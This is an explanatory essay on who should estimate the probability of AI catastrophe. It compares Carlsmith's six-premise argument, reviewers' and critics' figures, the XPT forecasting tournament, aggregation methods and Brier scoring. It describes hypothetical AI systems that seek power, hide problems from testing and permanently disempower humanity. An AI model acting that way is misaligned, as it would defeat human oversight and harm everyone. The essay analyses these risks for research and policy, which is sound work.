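# Who should estimate the probability of AI catastrophe: researchers composing their own figures, forecasting tournaments, or pre-registered methods

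## What an AI risk estimate is and how forecasts are scored

An AI risk estimate is a probability that artificial intelligence will cause a disaster of a stated kind by a stated date. Philosophers, AI researchers, economists and amateur forecasters have published many estimates, and those for roughly the next hundred years range from far below 1% to 10% or more. The disaster would happen at most once, and most of the deadlines are decades away, so nobody can score these estimates the way they would score weather forecasts. People therefore disagree about how to produce the estimates as well as about the numbers. Some want a researcher who knows the subject to build the probability from an argument. Others prefer to ask many forecasters and combine their answers. A third proposal is to fix the question and the method in writing before anyone sees a result.

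In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, argued for putting figures on AI risk. He said that congressional hearings and policy workshops on AI proceed as if the risks were large enough to matter, yet the people in the room seldom state the probability they start from. With a public set of reference figures, a reader can at least say "I am more worried than this" and explain why.

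### Extinction, catastrophe and existential catastrophe

The figures refer to events different enough to make most comparisons unreliable. Many of the best-known figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 participants. According to Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, the tournament defined AI *extinction* as AI causing human extinction or reducing the world's population below 5,000, and AI *catastrophe* as AI causing the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

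Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post on the results, points out that a few thousand survivors would still count as extinction. According to the same post, probably no event in recorded history would reach the 10% threshold. Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's people, but over decades.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an *existential catastrophe* as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses the same definition. Extinction would normally qualify, but so would some outcomes that humanity survives. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the examples of a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns, a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world, and a climate so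 damaged that the Earth can support far fewer people. She also notes that the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe if equally intelligent and sentient successors replace us.

AI catastrophes and existential catastrophes overlap, but neither category contains the other. If an engineered pandemic that AI made possible killed a billion people in three years and the world then recovered, that would be an AI catastrophe but not an existential one. If AI systems took permanent control of human affairs and killed hardly anyone, the result would be existential but would not count as an AI catastrophe. Someone's probability for one of these events therefore sets no lower or upper limit on their probability for the other.

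Deadlines and causes also differ. The table's figures come from Carlsmith and from Hadshar's comparison, which includes Ord's estimate and one from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. Superforecasters are people whom the organisers of earlier tournaments picked for their accuracy.

| Source | Figure | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 2120 |
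| Carlsmith | about 5%, later above 10% | Existential catastrophe from AI that seeks power | 2070 |
| Metaculus | 1.9% | An AI failure cuts the population by more than 95% | 2100 |
| XPT, AI experts (median) | 3% | AI extinction, as the tournament defined it | 2100 |
| XPT, superforecasters (median) | 0.38% | AI extinction, as the tournament defined it | 2100 |

Ord's 10% is higher than the superforecasters' 0.38% partly because they disagree about AI and partly because Ord's event is broader and has twenty more years in which to happen. Even specialists mix up these figures. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger at one point recalls the XPT's numbers for AI extinction as 6% and 1%, which he had earlier given for extinction from any cause.

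### Three ways to arrive at a figure

A *composed estimate* comes from one researcher or a small team who build an argument or a model and supply the numbers themselves. Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, split the road to existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand the value of power (65%).
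2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

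Each percentage assumes that the earlier premises hold, so he multiplies them and gets about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to above 10%. The product of the first four premises alone is about 14%, and Hadshar lists that figure beside the XPT's forecasts of AI catastrophe. The comparison is loose because AI could cause a trillion dollars of damage without killing anyone.

An *elicited estimate* comes from questioning a group of people using a set procedure and combining their answers. The group may be competitors in a *forecasting tournament*, whom the organisers score or pay for accuracy, or an *expert panel*, a fixed set of specialists who answer repeatedly. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the XPT, a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters argued with each other for four months. The same institute's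 Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has repeatedly questioned AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public since 2025. In both formats, the organisers choose the wording of the questions, the participants and the method of combining answers, but contribute no probabilities of their own.

*Pre-registration* means publishing a time-stamped plan of a study before the results are known, as researchers do in medicine and psychology. For AI risk, the plan would contain the exact question, the people or model that will answer it, the formula for combining answers, and the rules for revising the figure when new evidence arrives. Once the plan is public, nobody can secretly change the method to suit the answer.

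Pre-registration can be combined with either of the other two approaches. Composing and eliciting differ in who supplies the numbers, while pre-registration concerns when the method is fixed. A researcher could publish the premises of an argument, and the evidence that would shift each one, before filling in the percentages. Tournament organisers could publish their formula before the first forecast comes in.

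### Resolution, calibration and scores

Someone has to decide whether an event happened before a forecast of it can be scored. Forecasters call this *resolution*, and they write the criteria in advance to prevent disputes. "Fewer than 5,000 people alive" is a much more usable criterion than "the destruction of humanity's potential." Greaves imagines an AI-assisted totalitarian takeover of the world that looks permanent. An observer living just after it could not be certain that the regime would last. If existential catastrophe means an actual loss of most of the future's value, the observer therefore could not be certain that one had occurred. Carlsmith similarly does not think he has worded his own premises precisely enough to forecast in the sense that matters for prediction markets, where people trade on how a question will resolve.

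*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. A useful score therefore also has to give a better result to a forecaster who says 5% before dry days and 90% before wet ones.

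A scoring rule should also give forecasters no reason to misreport their beliefs. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and *strictly proper* if no other report does as well. They treat higher scores as better, whereas most of the recent literature, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), treats the score as a loss to be minimized.

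The usual choice for yes-or-no questions is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. To see why the rule is proper, take a forecaster who believes the probability is *p* and reports *r*. Her expected score is

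*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

Her report doesn't affect the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when *r* = *p*, so she does best by reporting the probability she believes. The squaring matters because if the score were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, her expected score would be *p* + *r*(1 − 2*p*), which is lowest at *r* = 0 whenever *p* is below one half. If she believed the chance of extinction was 3%, she would then do best to report 0%.

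The Brier score avoids that, but it barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. In the XPT, the median forecast for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts. If 2100 arrives without such an extinction, those forecasts will score 0.000014 and 0.0009. The experts' forecast is about eight times the superforecasters', but the scores differ by less than a thousandth of the scale. On an ordinary question that resolves "no", the gap between saying 60% and saying 70% is 0.13. The score also gives forecasters little incentive to report such small probabilities honestly. By the formula above, a person who believed 3% but reported 0.38% would expect a score only 0.0007 worse. If the extinction did happen, the scores would be about 0.99 for the superforecasters and 0.94 for the experts.

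One outcome therefore barely separates the two groups, and telling them apart would take a great many comparable outcomes. Scoring forecasts for 2100 would also mean waiting until then. According to Hadshar, the XPT's organisers used *reciprocal scoring* for dates after 2030. They asked participants to predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and rewarded those who came closest.

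Scoring works much better when questions are numerous and resolve soon, and superforecasters were identified using such questions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had for years asked political experts for probabilities and checked them against events, and the experts did not do well. When the US intelligence community funded a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015, he helped lead a team called the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers, scored them and picked out the most accurate, regardless of what they knew about AI. Karger said in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris that ordinary people could match experts in some domains and perhaps beat them. The questions were mostly geopolitical and mostly resolved within about a year. The institute's summary of the XPT, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, accordingly describes superforecasters as people with a record of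 accuracy "over short time horizons".

### Combining many answers into one

Combining several people's forecasts into a single figure is called *aggregation*. Suppose five people give 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 30%. The median, or middle answer, is 1%, and the mean is about 7.3%. A less familiar option is the geometric mean of odds, which gives about 1.6%. To calculate it, one converts each probability to odds (the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 30% becomes 0.43), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability.

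Each choice assumes something about the people on the list. The mean is right if one of them has the correct probability, the others add no information, and we can't tell which person is correct. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online essay, defends the mean on that ground and adds that the geometric method can break the rules of probability. In its example, exactly one of three outcomes must occur, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of odds gives every outcome about 32.5%, so the total is less than 100%. The drawback of the mean is that when most of the probabilities are small, one high answer can largely determine the result. In the list of five, the person who said 30% accounts for 6 of the mean's 7.3 percentage points.

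The geometric mean of odds treats differences between answers as ratios. Using it makes sense if someone who gives a very low figure probably has strong evidence for it. Changing the 0.1% on the list to 0.0001% leaves the arithmetic mean at 7.3% but lowers the geometric figure from 1.6% to 0.4%. A single answer of exactly zero would make the geometric figure zero.

The median is the middle answer, so it would still be 1% if the 30% became 90%. This is sensible if extreme answers are mostly noise, but it discards useful information if the outlier is the one person who understands the problem. The XPT's headline figures are medians.

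Commenters on *Average probabilities, not log odds* cited evidence from Metaculus that the median and the average of log odds (equivalent to the geometric method) both beat the plain mean on yes-or-no questions. But those questions had resolved, and no such record exists for human extinction. An analyst who sees the five answers before choosing how to combine them can report 1%, 1.6% or 7.3% and give a respectable reason for any of them.

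## The case for estimates composed by researchers

People who favor composed estimates think the main weakness of asking a crowd is that a reader who sees only a median or a mean cannot find out why one person in a group of five said 30%. They prefer a single argument with a probability for each step, because a critic can then say which step is wrong.

Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy on a team that wrote out the reasoning behind the organisation's views on AI. In the November 2025 essay *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith recalls that the team wanted a thoughtful outsider who did not trust the staff to be able to follow the reasoning and either accept it or show where it went wrong. The team modelled its reports on the charity evaluator GiveWell's public explanations of how much good a donation for malaria nets does. It knew that most of its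 audience would never read the reports closely, but thought it important that anyone could, and that others could at least check a part.

The other argument for researchers' own estimates is that researchers can spend longer on them. Carlsmith had years to work out what he thought about AI, while someone answering a survey may give the question a few minutes. The difference is smaller for the XPT, whose participants debated for four months, though they also had other threats to forecast. More time doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the political experts Tetlock scored had spent whole careers on their subjects and were still often wrong. But it does allow researchers to write out an argument that other people can criticize.

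### The reasons behind Carlsmith's figures

The highly capable systems in Carlsmith's argument would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. His 65% for the first premise, that such systems become possible and affordable by 2070, is the figure he gives the least support for. It comes from his own forecast of AI progress, which draws on other Open Philanthropy research and which the report does not discuss. He invites readers to put in their own number. Raising it to 100% would increase his total from 5.1% to 7.9%, while lowering it to 10% would reduce the total to 0.8%.

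He gives an 80% probability to strong incentives to build systems that plan and understand power, because he expects such systems to be very useful, perhaps necessary, for many tasks people want AI to do. Most of the remaining 20% covers a future in which collections of specialised systems do those tasks and no single system plans very much.

Carlsmith gives 40% to the third premise, that safe systems would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy. He thinks it would be very difficult to build a system that never sought power, since developers today select systems for measurable good behaviour and neither control nor understand their objectives directly. But a system needs to behave well only in the circumstances it meets, and developers might make much progress towards that by selecting against visible power-seeking during training. They would also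 fear lawsuits and public anger, and ordinary testing should reveal many problems unless a system actively hides them.

If those premises hold, people are probably building risky systems and are tempted to use them. Carlsmith expects the less responsible developers to use them first and the others to follow for fear of falling behind, so he puts the probability of failures costing over a trillion dollars at 65%. He doesn't go higher mainly because smaller accidents should have given warning by then and because everyone involved has strong reasons to avoid a mistake that large.

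A trillion dollars in damage is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, far short of nearly all of humanity permanently losing power. He therefore gives the fifth premise only 40%, although he thinks a world that had already let the damage get that far would be in serious trouble. He gives 95% to the last premise, that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe, and admits that he hasn't thought about it very much.

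Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to the product of the six figures for catastrophes that bypass one of the premises. For example, scientists might build dangerous systems out of curiosity even if nobody had a strong incentive to.

Other people can work on the separate parts of an argument in this form. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its claims to Carlsmith's premises, with separate entries for whether AI systems will know that they are AI systems, whether they will develop goals that conflict with ours, and whether they will seek power to achieve them. Evidence on any one of these bears on a particular number in the chain, but it is much harder to say how the same evidence should change a median estimate of 3%.

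### How far the total moves

The table shows how the total changes if the probability of every premise moves ten percentage points in the same direction, capped at 100%.

| Premise | Ten points lower | Carlsmith | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are possible and affordable | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 30% | 40% | 50% |
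| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 85% | 95% | 100% |
| **Product** | **1.6%** | **5.1%** | **12.7%** |

Few people could defend choosing 40% over 50% for a question like the third premise. Yet raising the probabilities of all six premises by about 10 percentage points multiplies the overall probability by two and a half, and lowering them all by the same amount cuts it to about a third. Carlsmith also tried more extreme low and high values that he chose himself, and his overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

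Changing only one premise affects the total much less. Raising the third from 40% to 50%, for example, raises the total from 5.1% to 6.4%. If half the premises are ten points too high and the other half ten points too low, the errors largely cancel. This could make the estimate look more reliable than it is, because errors in these premises will probably be in the same direction.

The premises share causes. Suppose someone watches governments handle a pandemic badly and decides that institutions are less competent than they had thought. That person should now expect more trillion-dollar failures and expect them to spread further before anyone stops them, so it would make little sense to raise the probability of the fourth premise and leave the fifth unchanged. Simulations that draw each premise's probability separately from a range make the same mistake if they ignore this connection. Carlsmith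 tried a rough simulation and found that it narrowed the spread of totals, but warned that it missed some of the correlations.

Shared causes also make the figures hard to choose. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless about AI. In the careful world, the fourth premise has a 40% chance of being true, and the fifth has a 10% chance if the fourth is true. In the careless world, the chances are 90% and 70%. The averages are 65% and 40%, the same as Carlsmith's figures, and they multiply to 26%. But the real chance that both premises hold is half of 4% plus half of 63%, or 33.5%. Multiplying the averages gives too low an answer because a trillion-dollar disaster would be evidence that we live in the careless world, which raises the chance of the fifth premise to about 52%. Carlsmith's method is sound as long as his 40% already takes this into account. Someone who forgets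 to imagine that the disaster has happened will choose a number that is too low, and readers can't detect the mistake from the number alone.

In *Dissolving AI Risk*, an entry to a contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund, Bates draws a different lesson from uncertain premises and puts the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. (The match with the table is a coincidence.) Bates argues that means are misleading when the uncertainty about each step covers several orders of magnitude, and that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. That may be true, but "probably low" is a poor guide to action for someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%. When deciding how much to spend on prevention, they should use the mean, about 10%.

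### What the reviewers changed

Open Philanthropy invited people to review the report and give their own probabilities for its premises, and twelve of the reviewers' answers are public. Their overall probabilities of catastrophe by 2070 range from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 2.8% and a mean of about 17%. Because the reviewers were handpicked, the median and mean are weak evidence of what experts in general believe, and each reviewer's own set of figures is more useful.

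The table gives five of them. David Thorstad is a philosopher, and Ben Garfinkel works on the governance of AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner later worked at OpenAI. Eli Lifland is a forecaster, and Daniel Kokotajlo was later the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*. The numbered columns are the premises, in the same order as in the previous table.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
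| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner disagree about a good deal, though nobody could tell from their similar totals alone. Both expect powerful AI to take longer than Carlsmith does, but Aschenbrenner accepts Carlsmith's figures for the next three premises. He disagrees with Carlsmith near the end of the chain, because he thinks that people could correct failing systems fairly easily and that even uncorrected systems might have values only slightly different from ours, or better ones. Garfinkel's lowest figure is for the third premise, because he finds it plausible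 that developers will find it easy to select for systems that don't seek power. Research showing that such selection fails should raise Garfinkel's estimate a lot and Aschenbrenner's less.

Thorstad's row is just as easy to read. He gives the systems a higher chance of arriving than Carlsmith does. His total is tiny almost entirely because of two entries, 0.1% for the difficulty of building safe systems and 0.5% for permanent loss of power. He wanted a positive argument that such systems would tend to seek power at all, and he doubted that humanity's loss of power would be permanent. Readers who disagree with his total can see which two estimates to dispute.

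This is the best evidence that composed estimates do what their defenders want, but it also shows how little agreement they produce. Twelve people read the same long argument, and their answers differ by a factor of more than a million. Some of this spread may come from wording. The review form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, told reviewers that some questions concerned "imprecisely operationalized claims" and that a loose sense of their view would do. Carlsmith accepts that two people who disagree about a premise may understand it differently. One anonymous reviewer gave the last premise a probability far below 0.1%, possibly after misreading it.

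Kokotajlo put the overall probability at 65%, although his probabilities for the six premises multiply to about 44%. Reviewers were free to give a total that differed from the product, and Kokotajlo was one of those who suspected that multiplying many steps gives too low an answer.

### Whether a long chain lowers the answer

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, gives the fullest version of that objection in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He calls the error the "multi-stage fallacy". People like to sound reasonably uncertain, he argues, so they assign each step a probability near 50%. With *n* steps, the total then tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject. Three steps give 12.5% and six give about 1.6%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that the method had produced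 it.

Soares's remedy is to let the probabilities of later stages become extreme. If the first two or three stages of a forecast come true, the person who listed them was probably right about how the world works, and the remaining stages deserve much more confidence than they did at the start. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver's analysis of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Silver divided the race into stages, and Soares thinks he overlooked that whatever carried Trump through the early stages would also help him in the later ones.

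Soares also tested himself. He gave the premises in a three-premise version from Carlsmith's appendix 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. His quick guesses on the six-premise version multiplied to about 69%. He took the drop as a sign that even he had not fully avoided the fallacy.

Carlsmith had anticipated some of this. His own figures for the short version are 65% × 35% × 20%, which also gives about 5%. If he had been putting "reasonable uncertainty" on every step, the short version should have come out near 12.5%. This is only weak evidence in his favour, because he was already used to thinking in six premises and deliberately kept his probabilities consistent across the versions.

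In replies that appear alongside Soares's comments, Carlsmith argued that some claims really do require several things to be true. One example is the prediction that next New Year's Day you will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Anyone estimating the probability of that should break it into steps and multiply. The skill is in dividing an argument into its natural steps, without adding more to make it look unlikely. If one hidden factor drives several steps, such as Trump being a very good campaigner, it should become its own premise. Carlsmith thought his own argument needed at least two or three steps, since AI has to arrive, making it safe has to be a real problem, and humanity has to fail to solve that problem. He also pointed out that someone who estimates the conclusion directly can overlook how many things it requires.

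Later forecasts of the premises hint at how large the effect might be. Superforecasters put about 1% on the whole argument, but their median answers to the six premises multiply to only about 0.2%, as Carlsmith noted in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Some gap could arise because a product of medians need not equal the median of the products. Even so, a fivefold difference is as large as many of the disagreements that people use these figures to settle.

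Soares's second complaint is that Carlsmith lists what has to happen for catastrophe, so survival needs only one of his premises to fail. Soares proposes listing what has to happen for survival instead. Perhaps humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare, a technical problem that turns out to be fairly easy, and competent researchers who take it seriously. At 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Soares says these are not his real numbers. He made them up to show that the same modest uncertainty can yield a 5% or a 77.5% chance of catastrophe, depending on who drew up the list. Carlsmith had restated his argument as a list of ways things could go well, but Soares replied that this missed the point because any one of them was still enough for survival.

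Lifland made a related objection using an analogy with board games, where good players think about the positions from which they expect to win. For humanity, such a position would be one in which nobody anywhere is likely to deploy an AI system that takes over. He thought readers of Carlsmith's premises tend to picture one system and ask whether it would go wrong, which makes them forget how many developers there could be. If twenty developers each had an independent 95% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all twenty avoided it would be only 36%. Lifland estimated a 30% chance of Carlsmith's scenario and a 35–40% chance of an existential catastrophe involving AI in any way. Carlsmith agreed that a winning position of this kind was important and that he could have stressed it more. But he thought that estimating the chance of reaching a good future in general would bring in too much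 else, such as human misuse of safe AI and dangers unrelated to AI.

He replied that the arithmetic in Soares's list works only if survival requires all three items. Humanity might survive with less than twenty years to prepare, and an only moderately competent research community might solve an easy version of the problem. Rearranging the premises can't settle how much probability to give those cases, because that depends on facts about the world.

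Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, a newer composed model, start from survival too but give it a structure opposite to Soares's. They describe four ways humanity could come through:

- scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- humanity bans the research that would make it so;
- extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying us;
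- people reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Any one of these is enough for humanity to survive. The authors consider each on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed, so the probability of destruction is the product of the four failure probabilities. If each protection has a 50% chance of working, that product is about 6%. If each has a 20% chance, it is 41%. They argue that anyone who wants to rule out a significant risk must be unreasonably confident in these stories, and that optimists should have to explain how humanity survives, not just criticize stories of disaster.

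Cappelen and his co-authors start their model from survival, but it still has the multi-stage problem. Destruction requires everything on their list to go wrong, so a reader who says "about half" four times will get a low probability of destruction. Shared causes matter here too, since governments that fail to agree on a ban may also be bad at overseeing powerful systems. The total is not comparable with Carlsmith's, because Cappelen and his co-authors look ahead a few thousand years and count near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy as destruction.

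### Whether an author can fit the steps to the total

A lone author can decide on 5% first and then find six percentages that produce it. Even an honest author who multiplies their first guesses, gets 0.3% and thinks "that can't be right" will naturally look for a premise to raise. Carlsmith acknowledges that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. He notes that he and most of his friends and colleagues worry about AI, and that this probably distorts his thinking in ways he can't fully correct. He also suspects that very specific pictures of the future usually turn out wrong. He says he tried to allow for these doubts in his figures, but a reader can't see by how much.

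Defenders of composed estimates reply that a published chain makes this kind of adjustment harder. An author who wants a higher total has to raise the probability of a particular premise and give a reason that specialists in that subject can check. If Carlsmith had doubled his result by raising the third premise from 40% to 80%, Garfinkel could have asked what justified the change. A survey respondent can double their answer for the same bad reason without having to explain it.

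This reply depends on the author publishing the steps every time the figure changes, and Carlsmith has not done so. When he raised the total to above 10% in a May 2022 note, he wrote only that his probabilities had shifted. If he had changed only the fifth premise, he would have had to raise its probability from 40% to at least 78%, because the probabilities of the other five multiply to 12.8%. In his replies to Soares, he said he was thinking of revising that premise because a world with a trillion dollars of damage might be closer to complete loss of control than he had assumed. Readers can't tell from the note whether that accounts for the increase or whether progress in AI made him more confident of the first premise.

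Carlsmith's latest public figure is vaguer still. In the November 2025 essay, he wrote that the technology AI companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying the entire future of the human species, but he gave no deadline or breakdown. He said he had grown more pessimistic because he had spent much of the previous year working out the most promising plan he could find for making superintelligent AI safe, and had concluded that it was nowhere near good enough. Readers can examine that plan, but they can't see how many percentage points this conclusion added to his estimate. He was also about to join Anthropic, one of those companies, and said that its culture and his financial interests there might distort his views.

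Ord's one in ten was always closer to this kind of figure. He argued in prose that AI could end humanity's control of its future and then gave an overall judgement, whereas Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of a list of premises. Like Carlsmith, Ord thought a rough number better than a phrase such as "significant risk", which one reader may take to mean 1% and another 30%. A composed judgement like Ord's avoids the multi-stage fallacy, and critics can still dispute the argument behind it. But a reader who is more optimistic than Ord about making AI safe has to guess how far to lower his 10%.

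## The case for tournaments and expert panels

Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had in mind. Supporters of forecasting tournaments and expert panels think any one person's figure will be swayed by such accidental factors, and that the best remedy is to ask many people and combine their answers. Organisers can also pay forecasters for accuracy and recruit them for their track record or profession instead of their views on a particular argument. Karger adds that a large group's figure makes a better public benchmark than one philosopher's.

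### Why many judgments can beat one

Suppose each forecaster's answer is the right answer plus some error, and that the errors are as likely to be too high as too low. When we average the answers, many of the errors cancel. If σ is the typical size of one person's error, *n* is the number of forecasters and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, the typical error of the average is

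σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

If forecasters' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), averaging 88 forecasts cuts the error to about a ninth of one person's. If ρ is 0.3, perhaps because the forecasters read the same websites and know the same people, the error falls only to about 55% of one person's, and adding a million more forecasters would barely reduce it further. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that everyone shares. The argument for crowds therefore depends at least as much on how independent the forecasters are as on how many there are.

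A more modest argument for averaging forecasts doesn't require them to be independent. Suppose five people give an event 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80%, and it happens. Their Brier scores average 0.29, but their average forecast, 50%, scores a better 0.25. The difference always equals the variance of the forecasts, here 0.04, so the average forecast never scores worse than the forecasters do on average. It can easily score worse than the best forecaster, who said 80% here and scored 0.04. Anyone who could have identified that person beforehand should have ignored the other four. With AI catastrophe, an outsider has no way to choose between Thorstad's 0.00002% and Kokotajlo's 65%.

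Taking the median of the XPT participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual performance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), a paper on AI and human judgement, also reports that combining forecasts helped both superforecasters and ordinary forecasters.

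### How the XPT worked

Tetlock and Karger applied for a grant to run the tournament in the summer of 2021, when the COVID-19 pandemic had increased interest in global disasters and Ord's *The Precipice* had recently come out. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that many people were citing Ord's figures, although they came from one person without specialist knowledge of every threat in the book. Other estimates were scattered across policy reports, blogs and a quick survey at a conference, and their definitions of a bad outcome from AI ranged from AI annoying people to human extinction. The team spent about six months writing precise definitions so that any disagreement among participants would be about the same event.

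The tournament's 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Hadshar reverses these numbers, but her table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.) The superforecasters qualified through their records in Tetlock's earlier work, while the experts had to apply. Two analysts independently classified applicants by their publications and work history, and a third person settled disagreements after a group discussion, according to a footnote quoted in a comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI. The others worked on nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general.

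The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had four stages:

1. Participants made their forecasts alone, before seeing anyone else's.
2. They joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts from every field, and revised their forecasts after discussion.
3. The organisers merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, which debated and revised again.
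4. Each team looked at other teams' forecasts, and its members could change their answers if they learned something new.

Every participant answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, such as how much developers would spend on the largest single AI experiment. Participants had to explain their forecasts at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words in total.

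The first stage kept forecasts independent, which averaging relies on, and the later stages gave up some of that independence so that people could share what they knew. An AI researcher could tell a superforecaster about a technical result, and the superforecaster could ask how often similar warnings had come true. But a persuasive teammate could also pull everyone in the same wrong direction, creating an error that averaging can't remove. The organisers collected forecasts at each stage, so they can check how much discussion changed the forecasts. Neither experts nor superforecasters moved the other group much.

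The organisers paid for both accuracy and persuasion. For dates after 2030, they measured accuracy by reciprocal scoring, which rates people on how well they predict each other's answers. They also gave prizes for good written explanations, to encourage participants to improve each other's forecasts instead of keeping useful information to themselves. A lone researcher normally gets neither reward. Open Philanthropy, for example, didn't tie Carlsmith's pay to the accuracy of his 5% estimate. However, reciprocal scoring rewards predicting other people's opinions, which is an unproven substitute for predicting events this distant.

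Some participants thought the tournament worked less well in practice than its design suggested. In the comments on the announcement, one recalls spending about 90 minutes on an initial forecast about pandemics, then waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten most of their reasoning. They also found many of the other participants' notes hasty and hard to read, and never felt any connection to their team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another participant wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements, because comment threads seemed poorly suited to such a complicated subject. These are only a few people's recollections, but they suggest that participants debated less than the tournament's four-month length implies.

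### What the participants forecast in 2022

The table gives the median forecasts for AI, with the number of people who answered in brackets.

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

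These figures are now historical. Participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The experts' medians also come from very few people. The 29 who answered the extinction question had applied to take part, so they were not a random sample of all AI experts. Even if they had been, the median for all AI experts could plausibly lie anywhere between their ninth-lowest and ninth-highest answers.

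The tournament has an advantage over a collection of separate estimates because the same people answered similar questions about several threats. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, almost twice their figure for AI. Experts and superforecasters gave nearly identical answers, about 0.004%, for the chance that asteroids, volcanoes or other natural causes would wipe out humanity by then, a risk for which history provides a usable rate. They disagreed about AI, which has no such rate. Karger concludes that the experts did not simply give higher numbers for every danger.

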